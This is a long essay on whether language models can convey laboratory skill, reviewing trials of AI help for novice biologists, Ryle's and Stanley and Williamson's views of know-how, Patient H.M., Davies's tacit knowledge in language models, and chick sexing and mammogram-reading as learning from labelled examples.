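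Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. More model users than internet users completed each step except the last step of DNA assembly. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people who are ahead at one step tend to be ahead at the next. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in one statistical analysis, they estimated that a novice was 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with a language model as without one, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the data do not establish it.

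At the end of the trial, participants took a non-verbal reasoning test made up of visual puzzles. Scoring one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture, similar to the increase of about 1.8 times associated with access to language models.

### Experts expected more

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence with the internet alone and 27% with models. If the true rate with models were 27%, there would hardly ever be only four successes among 77 novices, so the forecasters clearly expected too much of novices with models. But they expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial cannot rule that out.

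The 17 virologists in the survey made the least accurate forecasts, 30% and 40%. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions but no special knowledge of laboratory work, forecast 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the differences could be noise. Still, this is the error one would expect from mismatched saliences, in which experts overlook what beginners lack.

### What the trial compared

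Both groups had more written advice than they could read, along with videos and eight weeks to practise, so the trial tested what a language model adds to these resources. The internet group's results are a better guide to how far novices can get without a teacher. More than half of that group learned to keep cells alive for several generations, which requires sterile technique and the ability to tell by looking whether cells are healthy. Hong and colleagues remark that biologists had thought of this as a skill learned from a mentor.

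The trial had no group with a human teacher, so we don't know how many of these students would have completed the core sequence in eight weeks under an experienced biologist. It might be most of them or a fifth. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the failure came from lacking such a teacher.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration conveys things like sterile technique better than text does, which is plausible because a beginner can see in a few seconds how someone holds a bottle. But everyone had access to YouTube, so the trial did not measure its effect. The model users also divided their time among several models, and YouTube ranked above each one individually, but not necessarily above all of them combined.

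Over the eight weeks, novices with access to the models came to find them less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

### Two smaller comparisons

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with ten employees who had never done laboratory biology. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, and five had only the internet. Everyone could attempt the task, a common three-day exercise, twice. Four of the five with the model finished, compared with three of the five without it. On the first attempt, three with the model and one without it finished. A final instrument check found the expected product in samples from three people with the model and two without.

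We can learn almost nothing about the model from differences of one or two people, as Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge. Overall, seven of the ten participants finished, but they had the right materials from the start, and an expert stepped in when someone got stuck, sometimes just to help word a question to the model. The task was also easier than Active Site's, so comparing the two studies does not show how much the help mattered.

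Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices only on computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered hard biology questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds who could program worked on longer tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. The models were mostly of the same generation as those Active Site used. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them.

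Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, repeats the figure. It appears to be an odds ratio, which divides one group's odds of success by the other's. The odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are 0.17/0.83, or about 0.20, for the assisted group and 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, for the others. The ratio of the accuracies is nearer 3.4, still a much larger gain than any in the Active Site trial.

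Novices using language models scored 28% on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, while novices without them scored 5%. The novices with models also outscored experts without them, who scored 22% but had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Models gave no advantage on one long task, for which everyone had received the published paper containing the main method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper gave participants the help they would otherwise have got from a model. The result is uncertain, because some models refused to answer and the participants' instructions left out a required section. If they are right, models help novices partly by finding and explaining the right document.

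### Hands, bad advice and bad questions

Taken together, these results don't prove that models can supply the knowledge but not the skill. Novices in a laboratory may fail because they lack somatic tacit knowledge, the kind held in a trained body, but they can also fail because the model gave them bad advice or because they didn't know what to ask it. (Philosophers dispute whether a skill is itself a kind of factual knowledge, and the case of Patient H.M. bears on that dispute.)

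Pipetting was the task in the trial that came closest to pure hand skill, and about four in five people in each group eventually learned to do it accurately. Among those who succeeded, the median was five attempts for model users and eight for internet users. As with the sapphire measurements, people can soon tell from the result how well an attempt went. Under those conditions, beginners can train their hands without a teacher, and a model that suggests what to change may save them a few attempts.

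DNA assembly was different because participants had to work out on a computer which pieces to join, and by what method, before touching anything. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back through the model users' conversations and notebooks. They found that many of the 56 people the original analysis had recorded as requesting the right materials had asked for other pieces as well as the right ones. The original count had made it look as though nearly all the failures happened at the bench.

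Of the 77 people with models, 17 never requested materials for this task. Another 31 made their last attempt with the wrong pieces or the wrong method, so it could not have worked however skilled they were. The other 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Only 17 of the 65 people who failed had a workable plan. Some of the 31 would no doubt have failed at the bench even with the right plan, and the people who found it may already have been more capable, so 41% is probably too high an estimate of how often novices in general would succeed once they had a workable plan.

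Rodriguez and colleagues, at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, blame many of the bad plans on the models, which often gave incorrect advice at this stage. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same thing. Their model users sent their first request for materials sooner than the internet users, but were no quicker to send a correct one. These errors don't involve tacit knowledge, since the answer follows from the DNA sequences and a competent biologist could write it down.

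The questions people asked mattered too. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed badly on poorly worded requests. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, by 49% to 25% on one set of questions. The novices must have been ignoring good answers or asking in ways that produced worse ones, and those who deferred more to the models did better. But deferring would have been a poor policy for the people assembling DNA at Active Site, and a beginner has little means of telling whether it will help.

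A trial could separate these causes by adding two groups to Active Site's design. One would receive a protocol checked by experts, to rule out failures caused by a bad plan. In the other, an experienced biologist would sit beside each novice and type the questions without giving any advice. If both groups still failed as often as the rest, the likely reasons would be that novices lack hand skill and a trained eye.

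All these results concern models from 2024 and 2025. In a post published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the Active Site trial's researchers notes that four new models came out while the trial was running and proposes repeating such trials about every six months. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices, and they expect a new trial to find a larger benefit. Parry and colleagues' forecasters, who made their prediction before this reanalysis, expected only 7% of novices with models to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat. The September review still relied on the 2025 trial for its evidence on bench work. Better plans should help most with DNA assembly, where 31 people in the model group had bad plans, and should help less when a novice's cells keep dying.

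### Letting the model watch

In all three studies, the novices communicated with the models mainly by typing. A typed question includes only what the person thinks is worth mentioning, and the laser builders overlooked the long capacitor lead in the same way. A model that can see the bench might notice things the user would not think to report. YouTube videos show novices how the work should look, but the people who made them cannot see what the novices are doing.

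When OpenAI announced its work with Los Alamos in July 2024, it hoped a newcomer could point a camera at an unfamiliar setup and ask GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and speech, what to do next. Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT with video and voice before settling on o1. Volunteers had trouble placing the camera to show their workspace, and some disliked the voice or found that it interrupted too often. Most ended up relying on the text.

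The model also kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Many laboratory machines presumably have a red button, so the instruction was a reasonable guess, but it was useless for this equipment. *Press the Red Button, Dave*, a 2026 commentary on the pilot, criticizes most discussion of AI in biology for still treating help as a score on a benchmark. A written test would not reveal this fault unless it asked about that particular machine.

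Photographs did not obviously help in the Active Site trial either. About 60% of the model users uploaded images, and those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is only weak evidence that showing the model pictures doesn't help, since people whose cells were dying had more reason to send them. A photograph also records only the outcome, so if someone contaminates a dish by reaching over it, a picture taken the next day shows the contamination but not how it happened.

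Hong and colleagues suggest augmented reality as a better way to convey what people learn from demonstration. They point to LabOS, a system from late 2025 in which a scientist wears smart glasses that let a model see the work from the wearer's position and comment on it as it happens. Such a system could in principle do three of the things that Checkhov did in Glasgow: watch, interrupt, and warn that a change will make things worse. To give that warning, it would need to know what usually goes wrong, but laboratories seldom record their failures on video or describe them in papers.

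Seeing the bench is also useful only if the model can interpret what it sees. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments. It argues that earlier tests relied on images chosen for publication, which may leave out the ambiguous pictures and failed experiments common in routine lab work. Beginners most need help with blurred or puzzling results, and a model trained on published figures will have seen few of these.

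Working scientists seem to face a milder version of the novices' problem. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Experienced researchers already have the hand skills, so a lack of tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Cells also take days to grow, whatever advice a researcher gets.

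A camera would still not capture what the novice has to feel, such as how hard to press a plunger, unless the instrument records it. Laboratory robots avoid this problem by replacing the novice's hands, so they are better grouped with kits and other machines. For people who will do the work themselves, a useful study would compare novices using a text-only model, novices using a model that can also watch them, and novices with a human instructor, all following the same checked protocol.

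## Patient H.M. and whether knowing how is knowing facts

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both medial temporal lobes, including the hippocampus, from a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. The man's seizures fell from almost one a day to two or fewer a year, but he could no longer form lasting memories of events, and his doctors had to introduce themselves again every morning. Researchers, who called him H.M., found that his intelligence was intact and that he remembered his earlier life.

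The psychologist Brenda Milner gave H.M. a star drawn in double outline and asked him to trace a line between the outlines while seeing his hand, the pencil and the star only in a mirror. According to the open textbook *Introduction to Memory* (Atlantic OER), he did this 30 times over three days, getting faster and making fewer errors each day. In an abstract published by AAAS (2013), Milner recalled that on the last trial he was unaware that he had ever done the task before.

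Milner's 1962 report included no healthy volunteers for comparison. Later studies did, and found that H.M. started out worse than the volunteers on motor tasks but improved steadily. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) report in *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* that H.M. kept the mirror-tracing skill for a year. The amnesic patients in their study also did normally on a new pattern, so they had learned more than a fixed series of hand movements.

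Philosophers have argued over H.M.'s case because it seems to separate know-how from knowledge of facts, the kind of knowledge easiest to state in text.

### Ryle's regress

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is the case. His opponents, the intellectualists, hold that know-how is itself a kind of factual knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out several versions of Ryle's main argument against them. The simplest supposes that the intellectualists are right and derives an absurdity, here for a chemist weighing a sample:

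1. In weighing the sample, she uses her knowledge of how to weigh.
2. If know-how is knowledge of facts, she is using her knowledge of some fact, p.
3. To use her knowledge of p, she must first call p to mind.
4. Calling p to mind is also something she does, so she must use her knowledge of how to do that.
5. That knowledge must consist in knowing a second fact, q, which she must call to mind first.
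6. The same goes for q, and so on without end, so she never weighs anything.

Chemists do weigh things, so something in the argument is false. Ryle blamed the supposition that know-how is knowledge of facts.

Intellectualists reject steps 3 and 4. They argue that people can use facts without calling them to mind. Someone leaving a room turns the doorknob because she knows that this opens the door, but she need not think about that fact. They also argue that only deliberate actions draw on know-how. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, whereas a clumsy man who trips does not. If facts usually come to mind without deliberate effort, step 4 fails and the regress stops.

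A newer version of Ryle's regress argument is harder to answer. A person can use a fact cleverly, or stupidly, as when they apply a maxim to a case it doesn't fit. If using a fact cleverly takes know-how, and know-how is knowledge of more facts, then those facts must also be used cleverly, and the regress returns. Intellectualists reply that a clever use of a fact may be evidence of know-how without being guided by it. They also ask why Ryle's own account escapes the regress, since people can use know-how cleverly or stupidly too.

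Ryle had another argument, borrowed from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher adds a further statement, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too and still can't see it. Adding more statements never helps, because he lacks the ability to draw the inference. An instruction typed into a language model is also one more statement, and it helps only if training has already given the model the ability to apply it.

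### Grasping a fact in a practical way

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in *Knowing How* (2001). They started from grammar. To know where to find an Italian newspaper is to know a fact that answers the question "where could I find one?". "Mary knows how to swim" has the same form, so it should mean that Mary knows a fact that answers "how could I swim?". One answer is enough, as a cook who knows a single recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta. Their analysis, as Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, presents it, comes to this:

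*S* knows how to *F* if and only if, for some way *w*, *S* knows that *w* is a way for *S* to *F*, and grasps this under a practical mode of presentation.

The last clause is there because of an obvious objection. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." She is right, and her pupil believes her. He now knows, of a way to swim, that it is a way for him to swim, but he still can't swim. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, makes the same point with a football fan who sees a goal from a free kick and so learns a way to score one.

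A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. Suppose a man sees on a shop's security screen that somebody's bag is hanging open, but doesn't realise that he is the person on the screen. He knows something true about himself, but he won't close the bag until he thinks of that person as "me". Stanley and Williamson hold that swimmers likewise think about a way of swimming under a practical mode of presentation that spectators lack.

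Critics find the idea of a practical mode of presentation obscure, or suspect that "practical" just means "the way a person with know-how thinks". Noë concluded in *Against intellectualism* (2005) that Stanley and Williamson had given no reason to take their proposal seriously. Glick argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that the idea cannot solve the problem it was meant to solve.

The philosopher Carlotta Pavese explains a practical way of thinking by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular machine can carry out. On this view, a person thinks of swimming practically when she represents it as a combination of movements she can already make. Whether an instruction gives someone know-how therefore depends on what they can already do.

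### What H.M. had to be told

Bzdak uses H.M. as a counterexample to Stanley and Williamson. H.M. learned how to keep a stylus on a moving target and improved from day to day. But between sessions he had no belief that such-and-such was a way to do it, and he would have denied ever having tried. He therefore had the know-how without knowing the fact. Bzdak argues that crediting him with a hidden belief would not help, because a person would normally accept a hidden belief on reflection, and it would connect with other things he thinks. H.M.'s supposed belief met neither condition.

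In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013), Stanley and the neurologist Krakauer answer that someone told H.M. what to do at the start of every session of the mirror task. The psychologists Roy and Park taught other amnesic patients to use unfamiliar tools, and those patients improved from day to day only if they were told every day what each tool was for and how to use it. Someone who had to be told each morning what a racket is would not be a skilled tennis player.

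On this account, a motor skill combines knowledge of what to do, including how to begin and which action suits the circumstances, with motor acuity, the smoother and less variable movement that comes with practice. Motor acuity resembles the sharpening of eyesight with practice and is not knowledge. H.M. gained acuity, and the experimenters supplied the knowledge again each day.

Another of H.M.'s tests fits this account well. He never learned the correct turns in a ten-choice maze that he navigated by touch, but he became faster at getting through it over 80 trials.

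The mirror task is less clear. H.M. needed the instructions to know what the experimenters wanted, as would a skilled person new to the laboratory. They didn't help with the hard part, moving a hand that appears reversed. H.M. did better on the third day than on the first with the same instructions, so they can't explain the improvement. Stanley and Krakauer can call the improvement acuity, but Bzdak would reply that this assumes only facts count as knowledge, which is the point at issue. H.M. succeeded through learning, not luck.

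Stanley and Krakauer's conclusion is also weaker than intellectualism, because they hold that skill requires knowledge of facts but is partly something else. Opponents of intellectualism argue that if part of skill is not factual knowledge, then know-how is more than knowing facts, which is most of what Ryle wanted to show. Some intellectualists answer that the trained movement is only a precondition of know-how, as having working legs is a precondition of knowing how to dance. van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, object that Stanley and Krakauer still treat knowledge and skill as two separate kinds of thing. Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, supports Stanley and Krakauer, arguing that athletes who keep improving rely heavily on facts about what they are doing.

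Both sides therefore accept that H.M. lacked something an ordinary learner has and gained something an ordinary learner gains, but they disagree about which of the two should be called know-how. The distinction between knowing what to do and motor acuity is still useful for laboratory work. In Active Site's trial, many novices failed at DNA assembly because they chose the wrong pieces or method, while most learned to pipette by practising. Motor acuity is close to what Collins calls somatic tacit knowledge.

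### A calibration that has gone wrong

The two views can be compared on a skill that needs little from the hands. A chemist wants to find out how much of a substance a sample contains from how much light it absorbs. She first measures five standards of known strength, fits a straight line to the readings, and uses the line to convert later readings into strengths. Suppose she gets these invented figures:

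| Strength | Reading | Line's prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.214 | −0.014 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.384 | +0.006 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.554 | +0.016 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.724 | +0.006 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.894 | −0.014 |

The best line is

reading = 0.044 + 0.170 × strength

and its R², the share of the variation in the readings that the line accounts for, is 0.9975. A laboratory that accepts any value above 0.995 would accept this calibration. But the differences run from negative to positive and back to negative, which means that the points follow a gentle curve. The line also predicts a reading of 0.044 for a sample containing nothing. With five points this could be chance, but a detector nearing its limit would produce the same pattern. If the curve continued, a sample of strength 7 would read about 1.13, and the line would put its strength at 6.4. An experienced chemist would be suspicious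 and measure more standards.

An intellectualist would say that she knows a fact, namely that looking at the differences in order is a way for her to tell whether a calibration is bad, and that she grasps this fact practically. A follower of Ryle would say that her skill consists in looking at the differences without being asked, being bothered by this pattern but not by harmless scatter, and stopping the run. Someone could memorise the fact about curves and do none of these things.

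Even if the intellectualists are right that know-how is knowledge of facts, a text that states those facts may not convey the know-how, because they hold that a person must also grasp the facts in a practical way. Ted Poston argued that know-how can't be factual knowledge, because a person can pass on a fact by stating it but can't pass on swimming that way. Intellectualists reply that factual knowledge can't always be passed on by stating it either. A witness who saw a murder knows who did it in a way that a juror who hears the testimony doesn't. Stanley and Krakauer give the example of a punch-drunk boxer who can't describe how he fights a left-hander but can swing his fists and say "this is how". They count this as knowledge of a fact, but someone who only reads the boxer's words can't learn it from them, because the reader can't see what "this" refers to.

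Pavese's comparison with programs suggests that a written instruction will work when it breaks down into steps the reader can already carry out. Checking the calibration breaks down into subtracting, ordering the differences and looking for a run of the same sign. A language model can do all of these, so a sentence could give it the whole method. An instruction to grease a silk thread until the band looks right ends in a step that a model without eyes or hands can't carry out, however well it understands the words.

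If Ryle is right, stating the fact won't produce the skill, but a learner may still get the skill from written examples. Ryle thought that people can impart truths but "can only" inculcate procedures. Inculcation is gradual, and so is training a language model. A model trained on thousands of calibrations, each with the raw readings and a note of what went wrong, might come to react to a curve as the chemist does. Such examples are hard to get because scientists seldom publish the calibrations they threw away.

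The philosopher Robert Stalnaker describes factual knowledge as having information and being able to use it to guide action, and he counts stating it as only one such use. An expert may act on a fact she can't state. A language model may have the opposite problem. It may correctly explain what a curved pattern of differences means, but overlook one when a user asks only for a sample's strength.

Researchers could measure this by giving models sets of readings with a hidden curve and asking only for the answer. One model would have a textbook sentence about curvature in its input, and another would have trained on worked cases. If the sentence were enough, the model would have lacked only a fact, or a reminder of one. If only the training worked, a follower of Ryle would say the model had acquired an ability, and an intellectualist would say it had come to grasp the fact practically. A laboratory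 could still use the result to choose between the two methods.

### Davies's notion and language models

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies gave "tacit knowledge" a narrower, technical meaning. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule is not written anywhere but something inside the system carries it out. This falls between explicit knowledge and mere conformity. A program has explicit knowledge of a rule if the rule is written in its code or database and the program looks it up. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour happens to fit it. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform both to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils, and its answers alone might not show which, if either, it uses.

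Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can meet this standard. Davies set three conditions, which Budding illustrates with sentences about the Eiffel Tower:

- Semantic description. The system's inputs and outputs must stand for something. Sentences do.
- Causal systematicity. Where several inputs call for the same answer for the same reason, one internal mechanism must be responsible. "The Eiffel Tower is in…" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to…" should both reach "Paris" by way of the same mechanism. A system that had memorised each sentence separately would fail.
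- Syntactic structure. Inputs with the same meaning must share some physical property inside the system, which sets that mechanism going.

The second condition lets researchers tell the systems apart by changing the mechanism, even when the systems behave identically. If several sentences depend on that mechanism, all the answers should change together, but if the system has memorised them separately, only one should change.

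Davies thought that neural networks failed the third condition. A network represents a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so no single property is common to all the cases. Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Language models turn words into long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Budding argues that this similarity is enough to send inputs down the same processing path, even if the lists are not identical.

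In 2022, Meng and colleagues looked for where the language model GPT-J stores facts. They scrambled the model's internal activity until it gave a wrong answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to find which pieces brought the right answer back. They then changed the parameters in the part of the model they had found so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The model mostly gave the new city in reworded sentences too, and its answers on unrelated subjects mostly stayed the same.

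Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The new answer did not always carry over, and some unrelated answers changed. Hase and colleagues later found that edits at other places in the model worked about as well, so the search may not show where a fact is stored. Meng and colleagues also attached the new city to the model's internal pattern for the words "Eiffel Tower", and the reworded sentences contained those words. The edit's success shows that the sentences share a path, as Budding's argument requires, but it is weaker evidence that the model's original knowledge that the tower is in Paris worked the same way.

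Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense can be easy to put into words, as with the location of the Eiffel Tower. Showing that a model has such knowledge therefore does not show that it has a chemist's unwritten judgment, or the knowledge that Collins and Thorne say scientists acquire in closed groups. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) sets Budding's argument beside Collins and Thorne's. The two are compatible, because Davies's conditions concern how a system holds a rule, while Collins and Thorne's argument concerns where people learn one. Some philosophers also doubt that Davies's tacit states are knowledge, since they may serve one narrow purpose and be unconnected to the speaker's other beliefs. For much the same reason, Bzdak denied that H.M. had beliefs about his tasks.

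Davies's test could still be useful for a skill like the chemist's. A model that flags curved calibrations for light detectors might have learned what a curve means, or only that warnings about detectors tend to appear in certain kinds of report. Researchers could find whatever inside the model responds to the curve, suppress it, and see whether the model also stops flagging curves in the calibration of thermometers and balances.

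## Chick sexing, X-ray reading and learning to see from labelled examples

A radiologist who is suspicious of a shadow on a chest X-ray often can't quantify that suspicion, as a chemist can when she doubts her calibration. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Michael Polanyi called this kind of skill connoisseurship, the ability to judge by looking, tasting or touching. He held that people learn it from examples, under someone who already has it.

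Chalmers (2013), in *What is this thing called Science?*, reprints Polanyi's example of a medical student on a course about lung disease. In a darkened room, the student watches shadows on a screen placed against a patient's chest while a radiologist discusses them with his assistants. At first he sees only the heart, the ribs and "a few spidery blotches", and the experts seem to him to be making up the rest. After some weeks of listening and looking at new cases, he begins to forget the ribs and see the lungs. Eventually he sees scars and signs of infection, and most of the radiologist's remarks make sense to him.

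The student sees the X-rays while hearing remarks about them, and he needs both. The remarks mean little until he can see what they refer to, but they also draw his eye to the right shadow. A text-trained model is like a student who hears the remarks but can't see the X-rays.

Polanyi thought the same was true of naming insects, of which biologists then knew 800,000 species, and he compared both skills to recognising a face. The British police kept a file of 550 facial features, such as eyes, lips and chins, which witnesses could use to assemble a likeness. Even a good likeness was only one clue among several. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised him only when he saw a film of the man walking about. Such skills may go unwritten either because people have not found the features that matter or because a list of features is not enough.

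### What nobody had told the chick sexers

Egg producers want to remove male chicks early because males eat feed but lay no eggs. However, outward signs of sex such as the comb appear only about a month after hatching. In the late 1920s, Japanese researchers found that a pinhead-sized bump just inside the chick's vent differs between the sexes. Professional sexers learned to squeeze the vent open, glance at this "bead" for about half a second and sort up to 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy.

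Philosophers and psychologists like the example of chick sexing because the experts seem unable to explain their skill. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that they often claim to have no idea how they decide. In a remark from that paper, repeated in Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, a sexer quotes a colleague: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

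The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried and failed, on and off for almost twenty years, to find the difference between male and female chicks in a printed set of pictures. Then a newspaper profiled Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, describe how they watched Carlson work and asked him to circle the important part of each picture. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the male bead bulged outwards and the female bead was flat or hollow. They sketched the shapes, and Carlson agreed that these distinguished the sexes.

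They put this on an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. It explained that the bead was between or just above two large lobes near the bottom of the picture. A male bead would look round, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female one flattish or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. The sheet also had example drawings of each.

Thirty-six students and faculty members with no experience of chicks sorted 18 pictures by sex, knowing that half were male. Nobody told them which answers were right. The participants at Santa Cruz then read the sheet, and those at Buffalo did not. Both groups sorted the pictures again in a different order. Five professional chick sexers, with an average of 24 years in the job, also sorted the pictures.

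| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | none |

Guessing would score 50%. The researchers assigned people by university, not at random, but the two groups started at the same level, so the sheet is by far the most likely reason for the gain.

The pattern of mistakes is better evidence than the scores. Before instruction, the novices' accuracy on each picture correlated at only 0.21 with the professionals' accuracy. Afterwards the correlation was 0.82. The novices now tended to make mistakes on the same pictures as the professionals, which suggests that the professionals were also relying on the bulge, even if they believed they were using intuition. Before instruction, most novices had apparently taken a prominent bead to mean a male, a reasonable guess that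 fails for males with small beads and females with large hollow ones.

None of the professionals could recall seeing a simple diagram like this in training. They had learned by sorting live birds and having experts check the results. A good part of the skill was what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could have stated all along. Several of the professionals nearly did when they described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

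A minute's reading did not make the novices as skilled as professionals, though. The poultry scientist who published the pictures had chosen rare and difficult types. The professionals also disliked working from photographs, because with a live chick they can vary the pressure and watch how the bead changes. Biederman and Shiffrar estimated that with each type weighted by how common it is, the instructed novices would score about 90% and the professionals 84%. Both scores are well below what professionals achieve with real birds.

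At one hatchery in the 1960s, 90% would have been ruinous. It paid a cent for each chick a sexer got right and charged 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer who is right with probability p earns, on average,

p − 35(1 − p) = 36p − 35 cents per chick

This is zero when p = 35/36, or 97.2%. A sexer with the professionals' best accuracy of 99.4% would earn about 0.8 cents a chick, and a novice at 90% would lose 2.6. The professionals said they had reached 95% in about two and a half months but needed two to six years to reach their best. They spent much of that time learning rare types, and one sexer counted 45 of these for each sex. Chick sexing therefore seems to consist of one rule that fits in a sentence and a long list of exceptions that people learn by seeing them. Biederman and Shiffrar thought an album of the rare types would speed this up, because a trainee could compare side by side examples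 that might otherwise turn up months apart.

### Where to look and what to look for

The sheet worked because it described the sign itself. General advice about looking seems to help much less. The review *Effects of visual art observation on technical skills in novice healthcare learners* describes an experiment in which Kok and colleagues had some medical students inspect X-rays in a fixed order and others divide each image into nine squares and check every one. Neither group did better than students who looked at whatever caught their attention.

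Reading an X-ray may also depend less on any single shape. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* reports that experienced radiologists need only a split second to get the gist of a chest X-ray. They do worse when the image is upside down, even with more time, as people do with faces. The quick impression plays little part when radiologists see only a suspicious spot, cut out from the rest of the chest, so it must depend on the whole picture.

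Radiologists can still put some of what they do into words. *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* recorded what people said while reading X-rays of children's elbows. Some recognised a fracture at once, which was more common among experts. Others searched deliberately, applied a rule or reasoned from an earlier case. A textbook could teach the rules and the order of search, but someone who recognises a fracture at once may be able to report only the diagnosis.

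### Learning from labels

A computer can learn such a skill without anyone finding the rule. In supervised learning, developers collect examples, label each with the right answer and adjust a program until its answers match the labels. Apprentice chick sexers learned in a similar way, by sorting birds and having an expert correct them.

Suppose a very simple program looks at two features of a chick's bead. Shape is +1 if the bead bulges and −1 if it is hollow, and size is +1 if it is large and −1 if it is small. The program multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score z, and converts the score into a probability that the chick is male:

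p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A loss function measures how bad the answer was. If the chick is male, the loss is −log p, the same penalty developers use to train a language model. If it is female, the loss is −log(1 − p). To reduce the loss, the training procedure changes each weight by

(y − p) × feature

where y is 1 for a male and 0 for a female. (Developers normally take smaller steps.) Let the program begin with the novices' mistake and judge by size alone. It then sees two awkward chicks, a male with a small round bead and a female with a large hollow one.

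| | Weight on shape | Weight on size |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 1 |
| After the small-beaded male | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| After the large-beaded female | 1.12 | −0.12 |

The program gave the first chick only a 27% chance of being male, so its weights changed a lot. After two labelled examples, it relies almost entirely on shape, although nobody told it that shape matters.

This example makes the task far too easy because it gives the program shape and size ready-made. Programs for reading mammograms start with the brightness of each point in the image. Many are convolutional neural networks, which pass small grids of weights across the image. Each grid responds to a pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. Experts supply only the labels, so the network has to develop its own features as well as learn how much each one counts. Training does both by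 adjusting the weights in every layer on the same principle. The trained network may have millions of weights, none of them marked as representing a feature such as a bulge.

### Whose judgment the labels record

A program that learns only from experts' labels might seem unable to do better than the experts, but it can if their mistakes are random. Suppose experts looking at a certain kind of tumour call it cancer 80% of the time, and miss the other 20% through haste or tiredness. Let q be the share of labels that read "cancer". The program's average loss on these images is

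−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q. The program therefore learns to give such images an 80% chance of cancer. If it flags everything above 50%, it flags all of them, including those the experts would have missed.

A program trained on experts' answers learns the mistakes they share and cannot correct them. One of Biederman and Shiffrar's pictures showed a female whose bead appeared to bulge because of the camera angle, and all five professionals called it a male. On the job, sexers settled disagreements by cutting the bird open and looking at its sex organs, which gave them another source of labels. They also sometimes hid their uncertainty by putting doubtful chicks in with the males, and a program trained on the contents of the trays would have learned that habit too.

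For a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), the label can come from a radiologist's opinion, a biopsy, or the woman's health over the following years. Her later health can show that the radiologists were wrong. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women in southern Sweden who had interval cancer, meaning cancer diagnosed between two rounds of screening (*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*). The original readers had not found these cancers at screening, so a program that imitated them perfectly would not have found any either. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a convolutional network called Transpara correctly classifies about half of interval cancers. That figure is hard to interpret without the number of healthy women the program also flags, because a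 program that flagged everybody would catch every cancer.

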